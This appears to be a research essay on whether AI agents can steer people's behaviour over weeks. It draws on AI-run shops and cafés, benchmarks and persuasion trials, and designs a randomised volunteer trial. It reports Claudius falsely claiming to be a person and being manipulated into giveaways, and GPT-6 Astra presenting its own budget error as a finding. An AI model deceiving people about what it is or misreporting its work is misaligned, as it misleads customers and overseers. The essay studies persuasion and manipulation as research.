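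The replay makes it less likely that the verdict was a quirk of one model, but it doesn't address the failure that mattered. Judging a worker who has been late 17 times is easy once somebody has pointed to the handbook and asked the question. A more useful replay would begin after the third late arrival, give each model only the files Luna had that day, and see which issued a warning without being asked.

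One later incident suggests that a newer model would not necessarily have done so. In July, when Luna was running on Claude Fable 5, an employee told it they would be half an hour late, then went silent and opened the shop 91 minutes late. News Anyway reports that Luna logged this as "no issue" and replied, "no stress, get here safe". The reply is defensible, since the employee might have been in an accident, but the log entry is harder to defend, because a rule that depends on counting late arrivals will never take effect if the manager records them as no issue.

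That is a single lapse, and a fair comparison of the models would need many more. The models also changed during the experiment. The founders told KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* that they would switch to better models as companies released them, and The Next Web names an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the one behind Luna. Several models may therefore have dealt with the lateness over those months, each reading notes left by an earlier one. If the notes didn't mention the handbook, nothing would have prompted even a more capable model to look for it. In that case, the easiest fix is probably in the scaffold, for example a program that counts late arrivals and prompts the model at the third.

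The shop has not met its own goal either. Luna predicted a profit within three months, but according to NDTV, the bank balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later. (The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* reports a loss of $62,000 after four months, a figure that may actually be the remaining balance.) The fall of about $39,000 is close to five months' rent, though it is unclear whether the rent came out of that account. The local news site SFGate found no customers when it visited in September, according to Slashdot's summary, *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Most new shops lose money at first, so the losses alone are weak evidence about whether Luna can manage people. But they do show that months of other people's work had not yet produced the profit Luna was aiming for.

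### When people steer the agent

The late worker may have learned over several weeks that lateness had no consequences. The Hustle reports that Luna answered late arrivals with "no worries", granted days off even when that meant closing the shop, and offered to lend employees money. Over a long period, people learn what an agent will tolerate, and an agent that gives way easily may adapt to them more than they adapt to it.

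The clearest examples come from Project Vend, in which Anthropic and Andon Labs put a Claude agent called Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's lunchroom. Claudius did well at tasks that didn't require it to resist people. Anthropic recounts that it quickly found two suppliers when somebody asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk. But staff talked it into handing out discount codes, which other customers used to get their own prices reduced afterwards. It gave away a bag of chips and a tungsten cube, and sold other cubes at a loss. It also once claimed to be a person wearing a blue blazer.

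A customer pointed out that Claudius was selling Coke Zero for $3 beside an employee fridge where the same drink was free, but Anthropic notes that Claudius did not change course. It gave in to requests that cost it money but ignored a remark that might have saved some, so it wasn't simply obeying whoever spoke last. This may be because models learn in training to do what people ask, and the remark about the fridge contained no request. To act on it, Claudius would have had to connect it to the goal of making a profit. If that explanation is right, Claudius failed to keep pursuing its goal, even though the goal was in its instructions throughout.

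This weakness does more harm when an agent deals with more people. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven vending machines with more than 500 users. If each user had a 1% chance (an invented figure) of talking the agent into a bad deal, the chance that at least one succeeded would be over 99%. With 24 park volunteers, it would be about 21%. One success can also spread, as the discount codes did. When Andon Labs put a machine in the offices of the Wall Street Journal, reporters manipulated it into giving away its entire stock.

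In the second phase of Project Vend, the partners gave Claudius a newer model, a customer database, inventory tools and payment links, and opened shops in New York and London as well as San Francisco. The Next Web reports that revenue improved and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic still found Claudius worryingly naive about contracts, security threats and impostors. Because the model and tools changed together, it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the better model. A payment link that requires the full price upfront would prevent some giveaways with any model. A database does little to prevent the remaining failures, which involved deciding whom to believe.

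These cases overstate the danger to the park agent in one way. Anthropic's staff and the reporters were playing a game in which they could win free goods, while a volunteer gains nothing by tricking the park agent. A volunteer's resistance would be quieter: they might ask to skip one week and then another, and an agent with Luna's habits would reply "no worries" every time.

### Eggs for a café without a stove

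Mona, Andon Labs' agent in Stockholm, runs a café. According to Fortune (2026), when the café needed a barista, the lead agent posted the listing, read the applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers, all without a human decision. The hiring seems to have gone smoothly, as it had in San Francisco. Job applicants already want to be hired, so hiring may be one of the easiest ways for an agent to get people to commit to weeks of work.

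Mona found running the kitchen harder. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs as saying that Mona ordered 120 eggs, though the café had no stove to cook them on. When the staff explained this, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they had to point out that the eggs would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes were going off, it also ordered 22.5 kilograms of tinned ones for sandwiches. The baristas eventually put its odder purchases on a shelf in view of customers and called the shelf the Hall of Shame.

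Mona lacked current information about the café it was running, and its first attempt to fix the original mistake was worse than the mistake. The staff kept the café working by refusing a bad instruction and explaining why. This fits the view that people can combine an AI's separate capabilities, but here the repairs came from the people the agent was supposed to direct. An agent that steers someone covertly can't rely on such help, because that person doesn't know what they would be helping with.

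### Gathering people without wages

Projects without paid staff are more like the park clean-ups that AI systems recruited people for. AI Digest, which documented those clean-ups, runs AI Village, where several agents share a group chat and work toward a goal set by the organisers. In June 2025 the agents planned an event for 100 people, and 23 came. It is hard to tell which function failed, since the agents may only have been able to reach a few people.

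The 2026 clean-up was a better test of whether agents can recover from mistakes, and they did correct the wrong park address in their files. This improved on Luna, which lost its own rule for months, but a wrong address is easier to notice than a missing habit of checking attendance. People still had to do everything in the park. Neither project tried to bring the same person back week after week, so a good turnout at either would have been evidence that the invitations worked, but not that agents can steer people for weeks.

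Curiosity is a strong rival explanation for both. An event organised by AI agents was a novelty in 2025, and some of the 23 attendees would probably not have crossed the city for the same programme from a human host. Luna concedes in a post that some customers visit the shop because they're curious about the AI, and that this brings them in only once. The shop was empty in September, as one would expect if Luna was right.

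### What the wage bought

The wage and the employer are better explanations than curiosity for why people work at Andon Market. Luna turned away students who had applied out of interest in the technology, and novelty is unlikely to keep anyone in a part-time shop job for months.

Money is one of the resources an agent can use to steer people, as Bengt did. If the park agent offers somebody $25 a week from its own budget, and the person comes only for that, the agent has caused the visits. But when someone else guarantees the pay, it becomes a rival explanation for what people do. Andon Labs would have paid the staff at Andon Market whatever Luna thought of them, so their turning up is mostly evidence of the wage's effect rather than Luna's.

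The late worker's record helps to separate, roughly, the influence of the wage from that of the manager. The worker came to all 23 shifts but was on time for six. The guaranteed wage was a reason to come, while punctuality depended much more on whether Luna, the manager, noticed lateness and responded. This is only one person, though, and a colleague quoted in Pirate Wires' *The first human fired by AI* (2026) described the worker as unreliable and strange to work with, so a human manager might have got no better timekeeping. Nobody ran a second shop with the same wages and a human manager, or with a printed rota and no manager, for comparison.

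People also follow the ordinary rules of a job without anyone influencing them at that moment. According to The Next Web, two doctors who visited the shop in June found the agent, Luna, offline, and the employee there could not take their money by any method because nobody had authorised it. The employee was following the limits that any employer places on who can handle payments, not acting under Luna's influence.

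The dismissal also relied on Andon Labs' authority. Luna thought the news should come in a conversation, so a person delivered it, and the worker left because Andon Labs had ended the job. If Luna had sent the message on its own, the worker could reasonably have asked the company whether it was true.

Luna did decide which applicants got the jobs, when they worked and what they sold, and their weeks would have looked different without it. It influenced what they did for months, and did so openly, but a scheduling program with a hiring budget might have had much of the same effect. The staff don't seem to have felt directed. One of them, who had worked at the shop since it opened, described his boss to Pirate Wires as "a damn near non-entity" and said the job was the easiest he had ever had.

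## How the step from parts to whole has gone in other fields

The shop and café that Andon Labs' agents run are single cases with no comparison, so they can't show how often abilities that work separately also work together. In three other fields, researchers have tested both the separate abilities and a whole task. Their results show whether success on the parts carried over to the whole and how long any gap between the two lasted, but they can't settle whether an AI system can steer a volunteer.

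### Beginners in a biology laboratory

By 2025, leading models were outscoring experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models helped beginners in a real laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people, mostly undergraduates, worked without guidance on five tasks modelled on virus engineering. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group had produced them.

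Three of the five tasks made up the core of the work. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five people without it (6.6%) completed all three, and the difference was not significant. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers estimated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further through the work, with a larger share succeeding than in the other group at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. AI seems to have helped people get started and keep going more than it helped them finish.

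One likely reason is that beginners can't tell when an answer is wrong. In one task, the models often got details wrong. People with AI requested materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones. Between the second week and the eighth, they became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped.

These results count against the view that people can join the parts, because here people had to join them and AI gave them little measurable help. The recruits in the scam compounds managed with ChatGPT, but they also had playbooks and team leaders. An experienced clean-up coordinator will notice a reminder that names the wrong park, while a beginner in a laboratory may follow a wrong instruction for days. The third view is therefore more convincing when the operators already understand the work.

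The trial is a less direct test of whether parts work together, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and set the tasks separately, so participants never had to connect them into one process. The gap it found was at an earlier step, between answering questions about a skill and helping someone use it. The persuasion trials don't have quite the same gap, since they measured changes in people instead of scores on a written test about persuasion. The laboratory results also come from mid-2025 models, and Hong and colleagues warn against using these results to estimate what newer or better-equipped systems could do.

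### Whole freelance projects

Paid work is a better comparison, because researchers have repeated the same test as models improved. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 projects that professionals had already completed, such as floor plans, animations and data analyses. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent received the client's brief and files, and three people then judged whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's.

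In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Nearly half of the agents' submissions were of poor quality, more than a third were incomplete, and some files wouldn't open. A common failure was a video cut short, such as one lasting eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to agents' inability to check their own work and fix mistakes. Steering also requires checking and recovery, and a test of drawing or writing alone would not have measured either.

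By mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was completing 16.1% of the projects, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported that the new model completed 41.3%. The best score had doubled about four times in 13 months. Progress was uneven, though. The previous version, Fable 5.1, had completed 17.9%, and GPT-6 Astra, a leading rival, 20.8%. Anyone who tested only those two models would have concluded that agents still failed at about four projects in five.

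Scores on smaller pieces of professional work rose over roughly the same period. Understanding AI's *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* describes GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark in which a model receives documents that explain a task and produces a new document. The two benchmarks cover different jobs and use different grading methods, so the comparison is rough.

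| Best score | Autumn 2025 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Single documents (GDPval) | 47.6% | Over 85% |
| Whole projects (Remote Labor Index) | 2.5% | 41.3% |

Whether the gap closed depends on the measure. In percentage points it barely changed, from 45 to about 44. But in 2025 the best model was 19 times as likely to succeed on a single document as on a whole project, and a year later it was only about twice as likely. The ratio is more useful to someone deciding whether to hand over a project, because an agent that succeeds two times in five can be worth trying, while one that succeeds one time in 40 usually isn't.

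### A research group's own work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, found a much lower success rate when it tested models on its staff's work. In an October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would still have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

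The same arithmetic appears in the sceptics' case. If a task has ten requirements and an agent has an independent 65% chance of meeting each, it will meet all ten only about 1% of the time. Some mistakes also spoil later steps. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a budget, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. The park agent would make a similar mistake if its reminders went to a dead phone number and it concluded that volunteers had lost interest.

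In November, Kelly Hong (2026) reported on a newer set of six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, not even the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. One of those two was Fable 5.2, which completed 41.3% of the freelance projects.

Bad luck is unlikely to explain the failures, because an agent with a 41.3% chance of success on each task would fail 11 in a row only about three times in 1,000. Epoch's tasks are probably harder, since they require an agent to gather context and use judgement, whereas a freelance brief comes with every file the agent needs. Epoch had also dropped a basic chart-making task, which it now partly automates, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it. Dropping the tasks AI can do tends to leave the ones it fails. But the remaining tasks are more like the park agent's work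 than most freelance projects are, because nobody can give that agent complete information about what a volunteer will want next month.

### Network exercises with many steps

In cybersecurity, the AI Security Institute has tested both the parts and the whole. It gives models short challenges that each test particular skills, and longer exercises in which a model must complete a chain of steps across a simulated network. One of these longer exercises has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

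No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's new model succeeded on 73% of them. It was also the first model to complete the 32-step exercise, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

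The short challenges did little to predict that difference. UC Today notes that Mythos Preview scored over 85% on one set of easier challenges, about the same as several rivals, and stood out only over long sequences of actions. Models with similar scores on the parts can therefore differ greatly on the whole. A test of persuasion alone might likewise give two park agents the same score even if only one could keep a volunteer coming back.

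About a month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the exercise in six of ten attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. If every step were equally likely to fail, an agent would need a 96.3% chance of success at each step to finish three times in ten, and a 98.4% chance to finish six times in ten. An improvement of about two percentage points per step, which a test of separate skills could easily miss, would double the success rate.

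Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely. If both versions had the same success rate of about 45%, they would still differ by three or more successes about 26% of the time. But the newer version also completed a second exercise in three of ten attempts. No model had finished that exercise before, so the improvement was probably real.

### How often the step held

In all three fields, success on the parts did not immediately bring success on the whole. Success on the parts was therefore a poor guide to what models could do when tested, though it was a better guide to what they would do next. In cybersecurity, a model finished the whole exercise within about a year of the first successes on expert-level skills. On freelance projects, agents went from failing almost completely to succeeding on two in five within 13 months. The biology trial measured one generation of models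 at one time, so it cannot show a rate of progress.

Three fields are a small sample, and probably not a typical one. Tests of whole tasks are expensive, and researchers are more likely to build and repeat them where AI companies are already working hard to improve. Fields in which AI could do the parts but never the whole task would attract less attention.

Still, these cases give reason to doubt that today's failures will last. The large British trial of AI persuasion appeared in 2025, so if steering followed the same timetable as the network exercise, agents would start to manage it around the end of 2026. Whether it will depends on how similar steering a volunteer is to working with a network or a floor plan.

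### Why people are harder to practise on

The institute's exercises had no active defenders, and a model was not penalized for setting off an alarm. The model's results kept improving as it was allowed to do more work, up to the limit of the test. A volunteer is more like a defended network, because they notice clumsy attempts and can cut off contact. An agent that responds to silence by trying harder, like the one that sent the flower courier ten messages, may lose the person.

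The freelance benchmark leaves out the same difficulty. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require dealing with the client, working in a team, or waiting to see whether the work succeeded, and the park job involves all three. The rise to 41.3% is therefore evidence that agents have become much better at completing and checking long pieces of work, but not that they have become better at keeping another person involved.

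Success at steering people is also harder to check than success at freelance work. Human judges took about 11 minutes on average to decide whether an agent had completed a freelance project, while checking whether an agent has steered a volunteer takes six Saturdays and requires a comparison group.

An agent could rate its own progress in the meantime, but the freelance results suggest that it would rate itself too highly. The Decoder reports that when researchers tried using an AI judge in place of people, it gave GPT-5.5 a score almost three times too high. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture, but its 3D model was flawed. Detecting this required opening the model and inspecting its shape. A positive weekly report from the park agent could hide a similar problem.

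The largest difference may be how much an AI can practice. Understanding AI argues that AI improves fastest where developers can simulate a task accurately. A robot can learn to walk in a simulation because the floor doesn't react, but learning to use a hammer that way is much harder, and people are harder still to simulate. Programming and mathematics are more like walking, since a computer can check millions of attempts.

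The freelance results weaken this argument somewhat, because scores rose 16-fold on projects that no program could reliably grade. Agents can evidently improve at work that is hard to check automatically, perhaps because skills they learn elsewhere carry over. But a park agent that fails halfway probably can't start again with the same volunteer, whereas the institute could restart the network exercise after each of the seven unfinished attempts, which averaged about 18 steps.

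Practice also takes a large number of people. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a change to the agent has doubled its success rate from 2% to 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual threshold for statistical significance, the developer would need about 1,100 people in each of two groups, all for six weeks. This requirement protects people mainly from small or careful operators. A neighbourhood group couldn't meet it, but a company with millions of users could, and so could a criminal operation that already messages strangers in bulk and doesn't mind losing most of them.

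Steering people is easier than freelance work in some ways. A freelance project fails if the client finds it worse than a professional's, but nobody compares a reminder about litter with the best one a professional could have written. The group can also take help from whoever responds, while a freelancer has to satisfy the client who placed the order.

The functions that join the parts may therefore improve at different speeds. An agent can practise keeping a goal, consulting its notes and correcting an address on almost any long task, so progress on freelance projects and networks should help it with volunteers too. It is much harder to practise telling whether someone who writes "maybe next week" is busy or has decided to quit. The agent has to wait for real people to show which, and those who quit may never say so.

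## How to design a multi-week test of steering

To test directly whether an agent can steer people, researchers can run an ordinary randomised trial for several weeks, give the agent the whole task with real people, and count what those people do. They have to make most of the hard decisions before the agent sends its first message, because both sides of the debate can explain away a result that rests on a vague claim or a weak comparison.

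### Stating the claim first

To be testable, the claim that AI can steer people must specify the goal, the people, the duration and what help operators may give. For the park, the claim could be that an agent with no human help after setup gets more newcomers to come on at least four of six Saturdays than fixed reminders do.

How researchers choose the people in the test matters most. AI Digest reports that its agents ended their clean-up project with 13 sign-ups, ten of them for a park in the Bronx. Those people had volunteered, at least one of them after reading an article the agents wrote, while the agents' formal requests for human helpers got no reply for days. The open invitation reached some willing people, but its success rate is unknown because nobody knows how many others saw it and ignored it. To test whether an agent can steer people chosen in advance, researchers have to fix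 the list before the agent writes to anyone and count everybody on it.

A short test can also give the wrong answer. *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (2026) first tested two kinds of personalised AI nudge for exercise over one week, and one of them improved people's fitness performance. In a four-week trial of that nudge with 31 people, the gains held, but improvement slowed after about two weeks. The groups were tiny, so the exact timing is unreliable, but a one-week test would have missed the slowdown.

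Measuring only at the end would hide the same pattern. *Talk2AI* (2026), a study of persuasive conversations with 770 Italian adults, criticises earlier work for treating a change of attitude as a single end point. Its participants each discussed one topic with one of four models in four weekly rounds. Measuring weekly adds little work to the park trial, because the organiser has a sign-in sheet every Saturday.

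### Choosing the goal

A neighbourhood clean-up is a harmless goal for the test, and researchers can record whether each person replies, whether they come, how long they stay and whether they bring a friend. With a goal such as "care more about the neighbourhood", the researchers would have to rely on survey answers.

Few people object to clean parks, so an agent that succeeds here might fail completely with a goal its volunteers dislike. The result is therefore probably closer to an upper limit than to an average.

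A test with only one goal is also weak evidence about steering in general. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding ranked six models by how often they manipulated in each of five tasks, including bargaining, debating and selling. The average correlation between the rankings for different tasks was only 0.055, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Six models are too few to measure any single correlation well, and manipulating often is different from steering successfully. Still, the best agent for parks may not be the best for another goal. Researchers could add two more harmless weekly activities, such as choir practice and a shift in a community kitchen, and state beforehand whether the agent must succeed at all three.

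### What to measure

The main outcome should be one number that the researchers choose in advance, such as the share of people who come to at least four of the six Saturdays. If they choose between four Saturdays, five Saturdays and total hours after seeing the data, they will tend to pick whichever makes the agent look most effective. The organiser who keeps the sign-in sheet shouldn't know which group anyone belongs to.

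The test should measure effort as well as attendance, because a person can sign in and go home. In their petition trials, Hackenburg and colleagues let people click on the screen up to 100 times to raise money for the campaign group. A persuasive conversation added only 2.3 clicks on average, and the effect was no longer statistically significant without one of the eight petitions, about child poverty, which is another reason to use more than one goal. The test should also measure whether people act separately from how much they do. In the contest with professional canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 6 percentage points more people gave something with the AI than with the canvassers, and those who gave donated about 13p more of their £1 bonus. For the park, the equivalent measures are whether people come and how many hours they work.

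To measure persistence, the test has the agent stop writing after the sixth Saturday, while the clean-ups and sign-in sheets continue for another six weeks. If 12 percentage points more people attend regularly with the agent than with fixed reminders, and the gap later falls to 3 points, persistence is 25%. A low figure would mean that the agent can direct people only while they keep reading its messages, but the result for the first six weeks would still hold.

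The last measure is whether people endorse the influence once they know about it. After the follow-up, the researchers show each volunteer what the agent was trying to achieve, which facts it held about them and any false statements it made, then ask whether they would have agreed to this. Asking before showing them this would reveal much less, because people may not realize they were misled. In the trials against expert persuaders, people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

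Answers given after a disclosure have their own bias, because people reinterpret what happened. Volunteers who learn that software was writing to them may decide they always found the messages creepy. The researchers can partly allow for this by making the same disclosure to people who dealt with a human coordinator. They can also offer everyone a choice with consequences, such as whether the agent should keep writing to them or delete its notes.

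### The comparison groups

Comparing five groups would separate the main explanations for good attendance. One group gets the full agent, which has a profile of each volunteer, notes on past conversations, a small budget and the attendance records. The table compares this group with the other four.

| Group | What the volunteer gets | What the full agent's lead over this group would show |
|---|---|---|
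| No contact | Only the public notices that everyone can see | The total effect of the agent's messages and help |
| Fixed reminders | The same prewritten text every Thursday | What the agent adds to a calendar program |
| Trained human | Messages from a coordinator with the same facts and budget | Whether the agent does better than a person |
| Agent alone | Messages from the same model on a timer, with only its goal and the latest reply | What the rest of the scaffold adds |

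Suppose that 30% of volunteers assigned to the full agent attend regularly, compared with 28% of those who get fixed reminders and 10% of those who get no contact (invented figures). If the trial had only the no-contact group for comparison, the agent would appear to have tripled attendance. The reminder group shows that a calendar program could have produced nearly all of that increase.

An effective agent can look weak if the material given to the comparison group is also persuasive. In their manipulation trials, Akbulut and colleagues found the AI least effective on health, but the one-sided cards that the comparison group read were unusually effective on that topic. The researchers presented those cards as reviews from focus groups, which people may have trusted more than the analysts' views and search results used for finance and policy. A multi-week trial should therefore report the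 attendance rate of every group as well as the gaps between them.

The choice of human persuader to compare the AI with matters just as much. The AI's lead was 4.6 points over expert persuaders, 5.6 over people who had done best in an online persuasion tournament, and 8.2 over ordinary online workers. Beating a student with an afternoon's training would be little evidence that the AI could beat experienced volunteer coordinators.

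The test also needs enough coordinators. If 195 volunteers share five coordinators, and 2% of the variation in attendance depends on which coordinator a person gets, the volunteers provide only as much information as about 111 unconnected ones. With 39 coordinators, they provide as much as about 181. The usual correction divides the number of volunteers by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of volunteers per coordinator and ρ is the share of the variation that depends on the coordinator, here 0.02.

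Agents have a similar problem. When AI Digest's agents had the wrong address for the park, everybody's instructions contained the error, so one mistake could have produced ten failures. Giving each volunteer a separate copy of the agent would make most failures independent. The volunteers are harder to separate, because people from different groups may meet at the same clean-up and compare messages, or bring each other along. Spreading them over many parks reduces this contact. Assigning each park to a single group nearly prevents it, but then the trial needs many more parks.

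### Switching the parts on and off

Comparing the bare agent with the full one shows whether the scaffold helps, but not which part of it does. The simplest way to find out is to remove one part from the full system and see how much worse it does, which is called ablation.

Hackenburg and colleagues ran an ablation on their persuasive AI by limiting its replies to human length and speed. The AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. Conversations lasted as many turns as before, so people leaving sooner doesn't explain the drop. But this ablation is harder to interpret than one that removes a single thing, because it changed the length and speed of replies together and so doesn't show how much each contributed.

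Removing one part at a time can still mislead. The volunteer's bad knee might be recorded in both the agent's profile of the volunteer and its notes. If the agent needs that information, removing either one alone would make no difference, and the need would show only when both are removed.

A factorial design avoids this by testing every combination. Profiling, memory and a budget can each be on or off, which makes eight versions of the agent, and researchers randomly assign each volunteer to one. The table shows invented attendance rates for the combinations of two of these features.

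| | Profiling off | Profiling on |
|---|---|---|
| **Budget off** | 10% | 15% |
| **Budget on** | 20% | 25% if the parts add, 30% if they multiply, less than 25% if they interfere |

Profiling alone raises attendance from 10% to 15%, and the budget alone raises it from 10% to 20%. Together they should raise it to 25% if their effects add, or to 30%, triple the original 10%, if their effects multiply. A result of 30% is therefore an interaction of 5 percentage points if the researchers measure effects in points, but no interaction if they measure them as ratios. They have to choose one measure before the test. Percentage points are the natural choice for an organiser who wants to know how many more people will turn up.

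Factorial designs also need fewer volunteers, because each volunteer contributes to all three comparisons. In their month-long trial, Kirk and colleagues combined five levels of warmth, two kinds of topic, and memory on or off. Each of the 20 resulting versions had only about 100 people, but the researchers could still compare 999 people whose AI had memory with 997 whose AI did not.

A switch has to work for the whole six weeks. An instruction such as "do not use the profile" is unreliable because the model may not follow it, or a volunteer may persuade the model to drop it. Before their trial, Kirk and colleagues simulated users who asked the AI partway through to act more like a friend or more like a tool. The AI's manner shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale when only a prompt controlled it, but by less than a quarter of a point with the steering vector, which works inside the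 model. For the park agent, the equivalent precaution is to delete the profile from the software and block the payment card.

The researchers should also check that volunteers experienced the difference. In the month-long trial, people given a warm AI with no memory rated it 13 points out of 100 more personalised than people given a cold one did. Something similar might happen in the park. If the bare agent asks about a volunteer's week in a friendly way, the volunteer may feel that it knows them well, even though it has no information about them.

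### Recording every human intervention

Unless the test records who helped, a good turnout can't settle the disagreement over whether agents can manage the whole job or need operators to fill the gaps. The AI Digest project shows how quickly credit becomes unclear. A volunteer called Alice spread the agents' message on Tumblr and organised a group of four for the planned clean-up. Inspired by the agents' articles, Alice also carried out the project's first documented clean-up, but in Philadelphia rather than at either of the target parks. The agents influenced that clean-up, but it doesn't show that they could steer someone toward their own goal.

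In AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised*, the same organisers later compared two fundraisers by AI agents, one in 2025 and one in 2026. The newer agents produced more impressive work but raised less money. Among the reasons the organisers give are that people could no longer join the agents' chat to prod and help them, and that agents had become less of a novelty. Both changed between the two years, so the comparison can't show how much each mattered.

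A useful log records when a person stepped in, what they had noticed, what they did and which volunteers it affected. It has to include hints given to the agent. Andon Labs' staff never ordered their shop agent to recommend a dismissal, but they asked it twice whether the worker who had been late was the right fit. Software rather than the agent should keep the log, because agents can be wrong about their own work. AI Digest's agents often wrongly concluded that they had fixed errors, according to its machine-written summary.

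The trial can then report the agent's score with and without human help. Suppose 60 of 195 volunteers attend regularly, and a person fixed a problem for 20 of them, such as a message sent to a dead number. The agent's score is 31% with help and at least 21% without it. The score without help could be higher, because some of the 20 might have come anyway.

Operators could be allowed to make repairs for a randomly chosen half of the volunteers. The difference in outcomes between the two halves would then measure how much human help adds. This would be the most direct test of the view that people can combine persuasion, profiling and access to resources. Staff would still have to be free to stop the agent for anyone's safety. If they did so for a volunteer in the half without repairs, that case would count as a failure for the unaided agent.

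### How many people it takes

Suppose the researchers expect the full agent to bring 30% of volunteers to at least four Saturdays, and fixed reminders to bring 18%. The second figure is a guess, borrowed from the share of people who did what the human partners asked when Gressel and colleagues ran their seven-day texting experiment. The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

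Here p₁ and p₂ are the two attendance rates. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.3576 / 0.0144, or about 195 people in each group.

The number of people needed depends heavily on the size of the gap. If the agent's true rate is 24%, which halves the gap, each group needs about 720 people. Detecting a gap of 2 points, 20% against 18%, would take about 6,000 per group. A trial of ordinary size would almost certainly miss a gap that small, but an agent that steers two people in every 100 would still be useful to anyone who can contact thousands of strangers.

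A result of "no significant difference" does not rule out a real effect. If 18% of people attended in each of two groups of 195, the true difference could plausibly be up to about 8 percentage points in either direction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly notes that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

Detecting an interaction takes even more people. In a design with two switches, the effect of one switch is the difference between two halves of the volunteers. The interaction is the difference between two such differences, each comparing groups half that size, so its estimate is twice as uncertain. Because uncertainty falls with the square root of the number of people, detecting an interaction as large as the main effect takes about four times as many. For a 12-point effect, the total rises from 390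 people to about 1,560. A 6-point interaction would take about 6,200.

A trial would need about 7,400 people to distinguish the two patterns in the attendance table (25% versus 30%). Few groups could run a trial that large with real clean-ups. A more realistic aim is to rule out strong interference, or a very large boost from combining the parts, and to acknowledge that the trial is too small to show whether their effects add or multiply.

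### Why dropping out is a result

Researchers usually make up for dropouts by recruiting more people. If 31% leave, as 10 of 32 people did in the texting experiment, each group needs about 284 recruits for 195 to remain. This keeps the groups large enough, but it doesn't account for which people left.

An agent that has no effect on attendance can appear to raise it by driving reluctant people out of the study. In a hypothetical study with 100 people in each group, 20 in each would attend regularly whatever happened. The agent pesters its volunteers until 40 of the others leave, while only 10 leave the group with fixed reminders. Among those who remain, 20 out of 60 (33%) attend regularly in the agent's group and 20 out of 90 (22%) in the reminder group, so the agent appears to have raised attendance by 11 points.

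The remedy is to keep everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, and to count people who stop replying by whether they attend. The sign-in sheet records this even for people who have blocked the agent. Some of them might still come every week because they enjoy it, but people who leave mostly won't, which shrinks the difference between groups that the trial has to detect. If none of the 31% who leave attend, the expected attendance rates fall from 30% and 18% to about 21% and 12%, and each group needs about 314 people rather than 284.

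When people leave also helps show why the agent loses them. If most stop replying in the first week, the agent has trouble getting people to listen to it. If they leave steadily, or just after it mentions something from their profile, it has a different problem.

Payment can hide all of this. Of the people who started Kirk and colleagues' month of conversations, 91% were still taking part on the last day, and the rate was similar for every version of the AI. That is very useful for comparing the versions. But participants earned £12 an hour and a bonus for completing each week, so the rate is weak evidence of how long anyone would talk to such an AI unpaid. In a steering trial, researchers can pay people to fill in surveys, but not to answer the agent or go to the park.

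### Keeping the agent the same

A company may update or withdraw a model during a three-month trial (including follow-up). If the park agent changes models in week four and attendance rises in week five, nobody can tell whether the new model, the weather or the volunteers' growing friendships caused the rise. Andon Labs' shop ran on several models within a few months, which is one reason its results are hard to interpret.

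The safest choice is a model whose files the researchers hold themselves. Kirk and colleagues used one, partly because their method needed access to the model's internal calculations, but it was far smaller than the leading models of the time. Researchers who want to test the best agents usually have to rent them, and should then record the exact version behind every message, including any substitute the software used during an outage. If volunteers start in several waves, with every group present in each wave, an unexpected update will affect all the AI groups alike.

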